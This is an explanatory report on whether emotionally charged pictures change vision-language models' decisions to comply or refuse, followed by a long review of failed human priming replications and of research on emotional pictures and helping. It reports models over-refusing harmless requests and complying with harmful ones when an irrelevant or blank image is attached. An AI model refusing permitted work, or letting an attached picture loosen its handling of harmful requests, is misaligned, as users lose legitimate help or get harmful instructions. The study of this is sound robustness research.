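# Can emotionally charged pictures change whether an AI model complies with a request?

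## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A vision-language model is a language model that takes pictures as well as text and answers in text. Most widely used chatbots are vision-language models, and their developers train them to carry out most requests and refuse others. Some researchers have asked whether the emotion shown in an attached picture can affect a model's decision to comply or refuse. The idea comes from psychology, where "priming" means that exposure to one thing changes the response to the next. Other laboratories repeated several famous priming experiments and did not get the same results.

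Suppose a tester asks a model, "How do I open a locked bedroom door from outside without the key?" The request is borderline because parents ask it, but so might someone trying to reach a person who has locked them out. The tester sends it once with no picture, once with a photograph of a coffee mug and once with a photograph of a crying child. The model declines when the request comes alone or with the mug, but gives full instructions when it comes with the child. The child's distress is one possible explanation for the difference, but there are at least three others that have little to do with priming.

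Compliance here means doing what the user asked, rather than refusing or answering only in part. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. If the person asking is a parent, the tester has seen this twice. Psychologists describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how intense or activating it is). A picture of a crying child is unpleasant and fairly activating. One of an empty street in the rain is a little unpleasant and hardly activating, and the picture of the mug is close to neutral on both. The mug and child pictures differ in valence, in arousal and in whether they show a person.

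### How a picture reaches the answer

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, so a picture has to be turned into tokens too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using the others, so that the numbers for a patch of wet cheek also reflect the face around it. A connecting layer, described in *LatentLens* (2026), maps these lists into the space the language model uses for words, which produces image tokens.

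A picture can produce many more tokens than the text that comes with it. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages over neighbouring patches to get 256 image tokens. The question about the door is thirteen words long. *AdaptVision* (2025) reports up to 20 image tokens for each text token in typical tasks.

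The model then handles image tokens and text tokens as one sequence and writes its answer a token at a time. With V for the image tokens, T for the request and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, *LRCP* (2026) gives the probability of a whole answer Y as

p(Y | V, T) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | V, T, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

V appears in every factor, and the formula does not separate relevant image tokens from irrelevant ones. If the model ignores the mug, it learned to do so in training. Suppose that after the door question alone, the most likely first words are "Sorry" at 52% and "You" at 44%. A picture that moves five percentage points from "Sorry" to "You" changes the most likely opening, and the rest of the answer usually continues from its opening. The same shift would not change the most likely opening for a request that the model would refuse 99% of the time. Borderline requests are therefore better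 for testing than flagrant ones.

### How models learn to refuse

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. To illustrate how brittle this method is, the paper gives two wordings of the same technical question about setting off a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the drier wording in full and refused the blunter one.

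For GPT-5, the company instead based training on whether the output was safe. The model learned to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The training reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A very helpful but plainly unsafe answer scores 0 (0.9 × 0), while a cautious partial answer might score 0.6 (0.6 × 1). If a picture moved a reply from full instructions to vague advice, a study that sorts replies only into "refused" and "answered" might record no change.

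*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one particular direction to a model's internal activity made it refuse harmless instructions, even though their wording stayed the same. The study recognised refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". An input that pushed the internal activity along that direction could therefore cause refusals even if it had nothing to do with harm.

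### Four routes from picture to answer

Most simply, the picture of the crying child can change the answer by providing evidence. If the photograph shows the child through the bedroom window, alone and pulling at the door handle, then the child is shut in and the model has a good reason to explain quickly how to open the door. But if it shows the child wedging a chair under the handle while an adult shouts in the corridor, the model has a good reason to hold back. Either change is proper, but only as far as what the picture shows supports it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), instructions in images have no authority by default, so a sign in the photograph reading "answer in full" should not affect the model's decision as an instruction. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not affect this point. Anthropic, which makes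 the Claude models, likewise wants Claude to treat instructions inside shared material as information rather than commands.

If the user instead attaches a stock picture of a crying child, with no door in it, the picture is not evidence about the door, but the choice to attach it may still hint at what the user wants. A model might have learned from its training data that a frightened parent is more likely than a burglar to send such a picture. Whether the model should act on that hint depends on the case. Under Anthropic's guidance, for example, Claude should generally comply when a user who claims to be a nurse asks about overdoses, even though it cannot check the claim, unless the context makes the claim implausible. Models are expected to infer intent from context, but anyone can attach a stock photograph, and it can also serve as a wordless plea. OpenAI does not allow moral pleas, such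 as a warning that thousands will die, to change how a model interprets its higher-level rules.

Hints of this sort are sometimes visible in the model's reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, sent harmful requests to ten open models with various pictures. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refused 90.7% of the requests as text and 76.9% with a harmful picture attached. In about half of the replies that changed from refusal to compliance, the model referred to the picture before complying. The picture therefore seems more likely to have changed how the model interpreted the request than to have affected its mood.

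A picture can also change the answer merely by being there. This report calls that effect distraction, though no one understands the mechanism as well as the word implies. The best evidence comes from a study very similar to the door case, but without the child. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding requests and 655 harmful ones to 17 open models. They tested some models with reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings. They sent each request without an image, with a plain white image, and with ordinary photographs. The white image clearly changed refusal rates in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. With the white image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of the harmless requests, up from 40.0%, and a version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of the harmful ones, down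 from 61.8%.

A single everyday photograph had nearly the same effect as the white image (the two shifts correlated at 0.97 across settings), while neutral filler text of the same length failed to reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where the comparison was possible and the image had a clear effect. Tests on the models' internal activity suggest that the picture affects the decision to refuse rather than the reading of the request. In most of the settings the picture came after the request, and because these models process text from left to right, it could not alter how they had processed the request's words, yet refusal rates still changed. When Zhang and colleagues stopped later positions in Qwen3-VL-8B from using the image tokens, refusals of 100 harmless requests dropped from 82 to 55, compared with 46 when there was no picture. They do not know why one model becomes stricter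 and another looser.

Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text and not the image, and Zhang and colleagues call that incorrect. The two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. Li and colleagues tested requests that are widely agreed to be harmful, and half of their models refused more than 90% of them whatever the picture, so refusal had little room to rise. It has more room to rise on borderline requests. Even in Li and colleagues' data, harmful pictures raised refusals of unrelated safe questions, from 2.0% to 25.4% in Qwen3-VL-8B. The text probably does determine refusal in clear cases, but the door question is not a clear case.

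The remaining possibility is carry-over, in which the picture's emotional tone changes the answer even though the picture has no bearing on the request and gives no clue about the user. For example, an app might automatically attach the day's news photograph to every message. If the model answers the door question differently when the photograph shows a crying child in another country than when it shows a smiling child, and other sad pictures have the same effect, tone is a reasonable explanation.

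Only carry-over resembles priming, a word psychologists use for two separate claims. Affective priming means that people judge a target faster or more favourably when they see it just after something of matching valence. Behaviour priming is the claim that brief exposure to an idea changes a person's later actions without their noticing. The two can predict opposite results for the crying child, so a researcher who accepts either result as "priming" has not predicted much. An unpleasant picture might make the door question look more sinister and increase refusals, whereas the idea of a child in need might favour helping and reduce them.

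The comparison with people is also loose because a person responds after the prime is gone, while the image tokens stay in a model's input as it writes the whole answer.

The difference in compliance between no picture and the picture of the mug mostly measures distraction. The difference between the mug and the child combines the effects of evidence, hint and carry-over, and repeating the test with the same two photographs cannot separate these effects.

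### How large is a change?

Suppose the tester collects 1,000 borderline requests and sends each one twice, once with the mug picture and once with the child picture. The model complies with 10 requests (1%) with the mug and 30 (3%) with the child, a difference of 2 percentage points. This result can be reported as a tripling of compliance or as a fall in refusals from 99% to 97%, which seems much smaller.

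The odds ratio avoids that last problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. When compliance rises from 1% to 3%, its odds go from 1/99 to 3/97, so the odds ratio is about 3.06. Counting refusals instead gives the reciprocal of that ratio. A rise from 50% to 52% is also 2 points, but its odds ratio is only 1.08. Starting from 50%, an odds ratio of 3.06 would raise compliance to about 75%.

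Cohen's d asks how big a difference is compared with the ordinary spread of the data. It is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, which for groups of equal size is √((s₁² + s₂²)/2), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. Suppose the tester uses many neutral and many sad pictures and works out a compliance rate for each picture. The spread is then the variation from picture to picture, and d depends heavily on it:

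| Mean compliance, neutral to sad | Standard deviation between pictures | Difference | Odds ratio | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 1 point | 2 points | 3.06 | 2.0 |
| 50% to 52% | 1 point | 2 points | 1.08 | 2.0 |
| 50% to 52% | 20 points | 2 points | 1.08 | 0.1 |

Psychologists usually treat a d of 0.8 as large, but even a very large d can accompany a tiny change in behaviour. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026) reports a d of 1.31 for GPT-4o in a cooperation game, where the model's selfish choices rose from about 0.3% to 1.6%. The formula above gives 0.93 when applied to the published means and standard deviations.

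Refusal studies need one further measure, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may be better at recognizing harm or just refusing more of everything. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with a threshold from signal detection theory. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones, the threshold is c = −½(z(H) + z(F)), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A lower c means a stronger tendency to refuse requests of either kind. A white image lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's c from −0.52 to −1.25.

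Whether a change matters depends not only on these figures but also on the number of requests and the harm the answers could do. With 100 requests per picture instead of 1,000, the difference between 1% and 3% would be one answer compared with three, which could easily happen by chance. With a million such requests a day, the same difference would mean 20,000 more answers daily. Hardly anyone would be worse off if those answers explained how to open a bedroom door, but 2 points would be a serious failure, whatever the value of d, if they helped people poison someone.

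## What happened when behaviour priming was tested again in people

Psychologists have particular reason to be cautious when someone reports that an irrelevant word or picture changed a decision, because they published hundreds of such results before attempts to repeat them began to fail.

### Old age and walking speed

Several early experiments suggested that reading hostile or kind words affected how people judged a stranger. In *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) proposed that such reading could also prime behaviour. They had 30 students at New York University take what looked like a language test, one at a time. Each student made four-word sentences from 30 sets of five jumbled words. Half the students' sets included words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "grey". The other half had neutral words such as "thirsty"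 and "clean". None of the words referred to slowness.

The experimenter then pointed out the way to the lift, and an assistant in the corridor used a hidden stopwatch to time the student over the next 9.75 metres. Students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. Bargh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 new students and got almost the same result, 8.20 seconds against 7.23. These are very large effects for a few words in a language test, with a Cohen's d of 1.04 and 0.79 according to Replicability-Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog.

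Nineteen other students took the word test and then answered questions about it, and only one noticed a link with old age. Another 33 rated their mood after the test, and those given the old-age words were no sadder than the rest. So if the result was real, an idea rather than a feeling had slowed the students down, which sets it apart from experiments on emotional pictures and helping.

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, doubted the reliability of stopwatch timing, so they repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students and timed them with infrared sensors hidden in the corridor. The four experimenters had no expectations about the outcome, followed a script and did not know which version of the word test each student had. The old-age group took an average of 6.27 seconds to walk down the corridor, and the neutral group took 6.39. Given how much the students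 varied, these figures are compatible with a slowing of up to about half a second, but not a full second.

They then tried to find out what could have produced the original result. They recruited ten new experimenters and spent an hour persuading half of them that the old-age words would make students walk more slowly, and the other half that the words would make students walk faster. The first student each experimenter met was an actor who behaved as predicted. Each experimenter tested five students and knew which of them had the old-age words. The experimenters also timed the walks by hand, because Doyen and colleagues had told them that the sensors were unreliable. The average times were:

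| What the experimenter expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

Students really did walk more slowly after the old-age words if their experimenter expected them to. When experimenters expected students to speed up, their stopwatches showed walks 0.63 seconds faster after the words, but the sensors showed no speed-up, so the difference came from the experimenters' timing errors. The experimenter also affected walking time more than the words did. The sensors recorded an average of 6.75 seconds for students whose experimenter expected slowness and 6.04 seconds for those whose experimenter expected speed.

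Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words do have an effect, but only when the experimenter's behaviour encourages the same response. Their sample was small for that conclusion, with 25 students per expectation, fewer than in either of the original experiments. Experimenters who knew which students had been given the old-age words could also have treated those students differently, in which case the words may have had no effect.

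Expectation may not explain the 1996 result either. In the original study, the experimenter packed the word tests in advance and picked packets at random, to avoid knowing which condition each participant was in. Doyen and colleagues wrongly say that there is no such precaution in the original paper. The precaution could still have failed, since a glance at the word list would reveal the condition. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two repeats of the study, the one by Doyen and colleagues and another from 2011, and both failed.

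### From Kahneman's letter to tests in many laboratories

In September 2012 Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate who had featured priming prominently in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, wrote an open letter to priming researchers. He told them that their field was now the "poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research", as National Geographic's *Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman calls for ‘daisy chain’ of psychology replications* (2012) reported. He said he still believed in priming, and to address the doubts he proposed a "daisy chain" in which each laboratory would openly repeat its neighbour's work.

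Some of the recipients thought the criticism was overdone. According to Scientific American's *Psychology Receives Challenge to Clean Up Its Act* (2012), the psychologist Norbert Schwarz compared it to the climate-change debate, saying that a few persistent sceptics were drowning out the experts. He was willing to join a daisy chain, but not one aimed at a single area of research.

The most informative tests since then have been registered replication reports, in which many laboratories follow one detailed plan, settled before anyone collects data, and publish the combined result whatever it is. Sceptics asked priming researchers to volunteer their own work for such a test, and Ap Dijksterhuis did. In 1998 he and a colleague had reported that people primed with the idea of a professor got 13 percentage points more trivia questions right than those primed with the idea of a soccer hooligan.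 More than 800 publications cited the study. When Dijksterhuis and two colleagues reran it twice to check the procedure, the difference shrank to 2 or 3 points and appeared only in men.

O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, planned the study with the original researcher's help and combined results from 23 laboratories and 4,493 students. Each student spent five minutes writing about life as a typical professor or a typical hooligan, then answered 30 trivia questions presented as part of someone else's research. The professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher, about a twenty-fifth of one question. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.71 to 1.00 points. Neither men nor women showed an effect. Only two laboratories had an interval that excluded zero, and in both the hooligan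 group scored higher.

After the experiment, 62.7% of the students said that there could be a link between the writing and the trivia. When O'Donnell and colleagues excluded these students, the professor group scored 2.07 points higher, with an interval of 0.57 to 3.57. This result gives some support to priming, which perhaps works only on people who do not suspect such a link.

The exclusion itself may explain the advantage. Judging by the numbers that remained, leaving out the suspicious students removed about 68% of the professor group but only 57% of the hooligan group. Random assignment had made the two groups comparable, but the exclusion undid that, so the students left in one group may have been different kinds of people from those left in the other. O'Donnell and colleagues also applied a similar exclusion to all 40 laboratories that sent in data, including those that had recruited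 too few men or women. The advantage fell to 1.24 points, and the interval included zero.

The other report revisited a study of judgment that behaviour priming had built on. In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had people unscramble mostly hostile or mostly neutral sentences, then read about a man called Donald whose behaviour could be seen as hostile. For example, he insists that a waitress replace dirty silverware. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. The relevant comparison had eight people in each group, and the published statistics may contain a mistake.

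McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, repeated that comparison in 22 laboratories with 5,610 students. They renamed the man Ronald to avoid associations with Donald Trump. Students who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him 0.08 points more hostile than other students did, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. But they rated a separate list of ambiguous acts, such as refusing to let a salesperson into the house, 0.08 points less hostile. Even if the first difference is real, a researcher would need 4,362 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

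Wyer had warned before the new test that its set-up might affect the result. His participants had believed that the sentences and the ratings belonged to separate studies, whereas the students in the new test worked through one long booklet in a classroom. But in 1980 he and Srull had reported the effect using a two-hour packet of mixed tasks.

### Two reviews that disagree

A few well-known failed replications don't settle whether behaviour priming works in general, and two recent reviews of the wider evidence reached very different conclusions. One of them, *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), combined 351 studies that measured people's behaviour after they saw a prime, such as the word "go" or "church". The average effect was a d of 0.37, and it held up under several corrections for publication bias. An earlier review, *On Priming Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues),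 found a similar average of 0.33 to 0.35 in 133 studies.

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, counted only close replications, in which researchers followed an earlier study's method as exactly as they could. They included effects on attitudes and judgments as well as on behaviour. Their review covered 70 replications of 49 findings. The replications had about 30,000 participants in total, compared with 3,000 in the original studies. The average effect size (d) was 0.72 in the original studies and 0.14 in the replications. Only 12 of the 70 replications had a result in the original direction that was statistically significant, meaning it would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no effect.

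All 12 successes came from teams that included an author of the original study. These teams ran 18 of the replications, with an average effect size (d) of 0.40. Independent teams ran the other 52, with no successes and an average d of 0.002.

Both averages can be correct, because they describe different sets of studies. Suppose a kind of priming has no effect, and researchers run 1,000 experiments on it with 15 people in each group. About 25 will show a significant effect in the predicted direction by chance. With groups that small, only a large difference counts as significant, so those 25 will have an average d of about 0.9. If journals publish all 25 and just 50 of the remaining 975, a reviewer who averages the published studies will get a d of nearly 0.3. Replications that are published regardless of their results aren't selected in this way, so their average d will be close to zero.

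Dai and colleagues applied corrections for this problem, but any correction has to assume something about how studies came to be missing. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that how well these methods perform depends on things nobody knows, such as how common questionable research practices were. Schimmack is harsher. In Replicability-Index's *Priming* (2026), he argues that running many small studies and publishing only the successes creates the illusion of a robust effect.

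The independent replications are hard to reconcile with a typical effect of d = 0.37. The median replication had 126 participants, and a study of that size would detect an effect that large a little more than half the time, so about 28 of 52 such studies should have succeeded. If the true effect were zero, about one would be expected to succeed by chance, and it would not be surprising if none did.

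### The defence of priming

Defenders of priming have argued that its effects are subtle and depend on context. A repeat might fail because an unnoticed condition, which psychologists call a hidden moderator, has changed. For example, the word "hooligan" may have meant something different to a Dutch student in the 1990s than to an American one twenty years later. Wolfgang Stroebe, a social psychologist, has added that published methods sections are rarely complete, and that copying a procedure exactly can be a mistake if the prime means something else in another culture. On this view, a failed repeat shows conditions under which the effect doesn't occur, and the original finding stands.

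No one can rule out that a moderator hid the effect in any single study. But a moderator that differed from place to place should have made the effect appear in some laboratories and not in others. In the 23 laboratories of the professor study, spread over 13 countries, results varied no more than expected by chance, though they varied slightly more than that when all 40 laboratories were included. Results in the hostility study also varied no more than expected by chance. This test would not detect a moderator that was missing everywhere, such as the culture of the 1990s, but in that case the effect would be of little use now.

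Mac Giolla and colleagues also object that hidden moderators would have to have cancelled the effect in all 52 independent replications. Special skill at running these experiments is no more convincing an explanation, since more than 160 researchers took part. If the original researchers know which conditions matter, they can specify them in advance and let others run the test, because otherwise no result could count against the theory.

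Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, accept that priming research had problems, but object that replicators picked particular studies instead of examining the literature systematically. The independent teams tested 35 findings and may have chosen ones they already doubted, so the average effect of zero may not apply to other priming findings. The objection does little to defend the famous results, though. Professor priming was among the most cited findings in the field, and its original author helped design the test.

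The best remaining evidence for behaviour priming comes from within-person experiments, in which the same people respond to both kinds of prime, often many times. In the studies above, each person saw only one kind of prime, so the researchers had to compare different people, who walk at different speeds and know different amounts of trivia. A within-person experiment compares each person with themselves. If people's scores under the two primes have a correlation of r, this multiplies the uncertainty in the average difference by √(1 − r). When r is 0.8, the experiment is as precise as an ordinary one with five times as many people in each group.

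In 2016, Keith Payne and two colleagues showed people words such as "gamble" during a simulated card game and found that they then bet more often. McCarthy and colleagues name this study as an example of a more promising approach, which uses many trials per person and only a short delay between prime and response. Mac Giolla and colleagues left out within-person studies because most of them do not report the figures needed to calculate an effect size, so their count of 0 out of 52 is not evidence for or against Payne's result.

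This result is more modest than the old ones. The word "gamble" names one of the player's two choices, and the player chooses almost immediately afterwards. In the walking study, "bingo" had to make students think of old people, that had to make them think of slowness, and the thought of slowness had to make them walk more slowly after the test was over. Evidence that a word can affect a choice so directly does not show that it can affect behaviour through all those steps.

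### What held up

Semantic priming, the oldest of these effects, is well established. People recognise the word "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse" than after seeing an unrelated word. The usual explanation is that activity in memory spreads from one concept to related concepts. The idea of behaviour priming adds a further step, from a concept to an action.

Affective priming of quick judgments is also much better supported than behaviour priming. In a typical task, a person glimpses something pleasant or unpleasant and then decides as fast as possible whether a word such as "sunshine" is good or bad. As with semantic priming, researchers measure the effect on quick responses over many trials, with hardly any delay between the prime and the word. The effect suggests that an unpleasant picture can briefly affect how someone evaluates the next thing they see, but it doesn't show that the picture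 would change what that person agrees to do.

### Why so many results failed

Of the possible causes, Doyen's second experiment shows experimenter expectation most directly. Experimenters who expect a result can produce it unintentionally, through their manner or the way they use a stopwatch. But expectation cannot be the only cause. In the original professor study, a computer ran the entire session, so an experimenter could have done little to create the 13-point difference.

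Small samples were a bigger problem. The original studies that Mac Giolla and colleagues looked at had 63 participants on average, and each walking experiment had only 15 per group. The next table shows why group size matters, using a true d of 0.2 as an example and the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05.

| People per group | Smallest d that counts as significant | Chance of a significant result if the true d is 0.2 |
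|---|---|---|
| 15 (each walking experiment) | 0.75 | 8% |
| 63 (median replication) | 0.35 | 20% |
| about 2,250 (professor replication) | 0.06 | over 99% |

A study with 15 people per group will usually miss a small effect. If it does find a significant result, that result must exaggerate the effect almost fourfold, because a smaller difference would not have reached significance. A large effect size (d) in a small study is therefore no reason for confidence in the result.

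Flexible analysis makes lucky results more common. A researcher may be able to choose among several outcome measures, leave out certain participants, or stop collecting data once the result looks good. With five independent ways to test an effect that does not exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 23% instead of 5%. In the professor replication, for example, leaving out the suspicious students changed a difference of 0.14 points into one of 2.07. O'Donnell and colleagues labelled that analysis exploratory and published it next to the main result, but in an ordinary small study it could have been the only result readers saw.

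Researchers can prevent much of this by registering their analysis before they see the data. Among the replications that Mac Giolla and colleagues collected, 1 of the 27 registered ones succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others. The difference was no longer significant once they accounted for several replications testing the same original finding, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Many priming effects may fail to replicate because the original researchers did not report studies that had not worked. Dijksterhuis himself raised this possibility in a reply to Schimmack, cited by Mac Giolla and colleagues. Such selective reporting would also help to explain why original researchers succeed so often when they repeat their own experiments.

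The published record contains signs of the missing studies. Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017), in *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*, examined 31 studies from 12 articles that Kahneman had cited in his chapter on priming. All 31 had significant results, but their median power, the chance that a study of that size would detect the effect it reported, was only 57%. If each study had a 57% chance of success, all 31 would succeed about once in 37 million tries. The true chances were probably even lower, because power estimates based only on successful studies are too high. In a comment under the post, Kahneman conceded that he had placed too much faith in underpowered studies.

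## Emotional pictures and helping in people

Reading words about old age or thinking about professors is very different from seeing a photograph of a crying child. In the human effect that models are said to share, an emotional picture changes a person's feelings, and those feelings change how the person responds to a request or treats someone else. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that pictures change feelings. The closest evidence on whether those feelings then change behaviour comes from research on pictures of watching eyes, photographs of people in need, and disgust.

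### Picture sets and what they do to feelings

Researchers who need sad pictures usually take them from a standard set that other people have already rated. The best known is the International Affective Picture System, from the University of Florida. It has about a thousand photographs, including babies, household objects, snakes and mutilated bodies. Raters scored each one on nine-point scales for valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how activating it is) and dominance (how much in control the viewer feels). Researchers can use the average scores to pick, for example, twenty unpleasant, activating pictures and twenty neutral ones. The Nencki Affective Picture System, made in Warsaw, has 1,356 newer photographs of people, faces, animals, objects and landscapes. Its 204 raters also judged whether the pictures made them want to approach or keep away.

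Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images* that the Florida photographs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that an outdated hairstyle can make people nostalgic when the picture is meant to frighten them. Most pictures in the existing sets also show European or North American settings. Behnke and colleagues therefore made a new library. They had ChatGPT describe older pictures or the team's own ideas, gave the descriptions to image generators such as Midjourney, and corrected the results by hand. In all, 2,470 people from 58 countries rated the pictures. Each picture appeared for four seconds, and a smaller copy stayed on the screen while people rated their emotions from 1 to 7.

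Pictures meant to cause sadness got an average sadness rating of 5.17 in the older sets and 4.96 among the AI-generated ones. The AI-generated pictures were probably slightly weaker because the generators' content filters blocked the harshest scenes. Only 52 of the 96 older pictures and 544 of the 847 AI-generated ones scored highest on the emotion they were meant to cause, so a picture labeled "sadness" may make people feel another emotion more strongly.

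A rating of 5 out of 7 describes how people feel, or think they ought to feel, while they look at the picture. Their general mood changes much less. In an example from Behnke and colleagues, average positive feeling rose from 2.72 to 3.01 on a five-point scale.

They also estimated how big a difference has to be before people notice it. They showed people two pictures side by side and asked which had caused more of an emotion. When someone answered "slightly more" or "slightly less" for sadness, the pictures' earlier sadness ratings differed by about a third of a point on average (d = 0.22). Across all the emotions and other feelings they measured, the smallest noticeable difference ranged from d = 0.05 to 0.29. If a "sad" and a "neutral" set of pictures differ by less than the smallest noticeable difference, they would probably feel the same to people.

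### Watching eyes

*Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (Bateson, Nettle and Roberts, 2006) reports an experiment in a coffee room at the University of Newcastle. The 48 members of the psychology division paid for tea, coffee and milk through an honesty box, and hardly anyone could see who paid. For ten weeks, a banner on the price notice alternated weekly between a pair of eyes and some flowers, with a new image each time. Weekly takings per litre of milk used averaged 42 pence in the weeks with eyes and 15 pence in the weeks with flowers, a 2.76-fold difference.

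The experiment has only ten data points, one for each week. In *Bateson et al.’s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, Carbon and Hesslinger (2011) corrected the analysis because payments varied much more in some weeks than in others, and the p-value rose from 0.011 to 0.054. One of the four other tests they tried gave a significant result. The images also alternated in a fixed order, so anything else that happened every second week, such as a seminar with visitors, could have produced the same pattern.

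Carbon and Hesslinger then had 13 people rate the ten images. The more an image seemed to watch the viewer, the more money people had put in the box that week (a correlation of 0.81). But payments correlated almost as strongly with how frightening the image looked (0.80). Any quality that eyes have and flowers lack would probably correlate with payments about as strongly. If the effect was real, the coffee drinkers may have felt watched or just uneasy.

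Many other researchers have since tested pictures of eyes. Stefanie Northover and three colleagues combined the studies of generosity, in which people typically divided money with a stranger or gave some of it to charity. They analyzed how much people gave (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) and whether people gave anything at all (27 experiments, 19,512 participants). Eyes had no significant effect on either, according to Northover's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The effect sizes were 0.03 and 0.13, respectively, according to *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity* (Fradera, 2016).

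Daniel Nettle, one of the coffee-room researchers, disputes that these results count against his experiment. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), he argues that the meta-analysis covered only studies in which people knew they were taking part in research. Such people already feel watched, and most of them behave generously anyway, so a picture of eyes can add little. He expects an effect where people don't know about the experiment, few other people are around, and few would otherwise do the right thing. He knows of no attempt to repeat the coffee-room study, and he cites studies that found the effect in similar conditions, including one on charity donations in a Japanese tavern.

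His point about what the laboratory results can show is fair. It also means that later failures to find the effect in online games, or in experiments that participants knew they were in, do little to weaken his claim. These include *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, 2021) and *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (2026). But field experiments have also failed to find the effect. For *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, researchers dropped 540 "lost" letters that looked stamped in 13 Dutch neighbourhoods, and people were no more likely to post those with eyes printed on the envelope. *Stylized and Photographic Eye Images Do Not Increase Charitable Donations* (Lennon, Grant and Montrose, 2017) found no effect on real donations either.

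The evidence on Nettle's conditions is also mixed. Northover notes that one field study found the effect only when few people were around, while another, which Nettle co-wrote, found it only when there were many.

The strongest remaining evidence concerns antisocial behaviour rather than generosity. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, a meta-analysis of 15 experiments with 2,035 participants, reports that pictures of eyes cut antisocial behaviour by 35%. The experiments averaged only about 136 people each, so selective publication could have inflated the 35% figure.

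Raihani and Bshary (2012), in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, ran an online money-sharing game and found that people gave more when they saw flowers than when they saw eyes. People who saw eyes gave about the same as people in the other control conditions. This matters for designing such a test because flowers had been the neutral picture in the coffee room, and a "neutral" picture can evidently have an effect of its own.

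### The photograph of one child

Charities often show a single child because they believe that people give more to someone they can see than to a statistic. The standard evidence is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). In the first experiment, the researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children and an envelope for donations. Some letters gave facts about hunger in Africa, while others had a picture of a little girl and a short description of her. People who got the facts gave $1.17 on average, and people who got the picture and description gave $2.83. This is a large effect (d of about 0.9, calculated from the published standard deviations), but each group had only about 30 people.

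The other half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people tend to give more to identifiable victims. They gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 after reading the facts. The lesson removed the difference by reducing donations to the girl, and it did not change donations made after reading the facts.

Small and colleagues attribute the effect to sympathy, but the girl's picture and story did not significantly change how upset, sympathetic or touched people said they were. Among those who saw the girl without the lesson, people with stronger feelings gave more (a correlation of 0.55). This correlation would also appear if generous people have stronger feelings about hungry children.

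A more basic problem for anyone interested in pictures is that the two letters differed in much more than the photograph, as *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out. The letter about the girl told a story, concerned only a child and explained how the money would help her. The other letter listed facts, included adults and did not say what donations would do.

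Hart and colleagues separated these features in an experiment with 1,085 Americans. Everyone read nearly the same story, about either one hungry girl or many girls in Kenya, with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. The researchers used photographs of three different children, so that the result would not depend on one face. Neither the photograph nor the number of girls significantly changed how much people said they would give, and the photograph did not make them report feeling worse. The donations were more hypothetical than in the original study, because people were deciding what to do with a $50 prize they might win.

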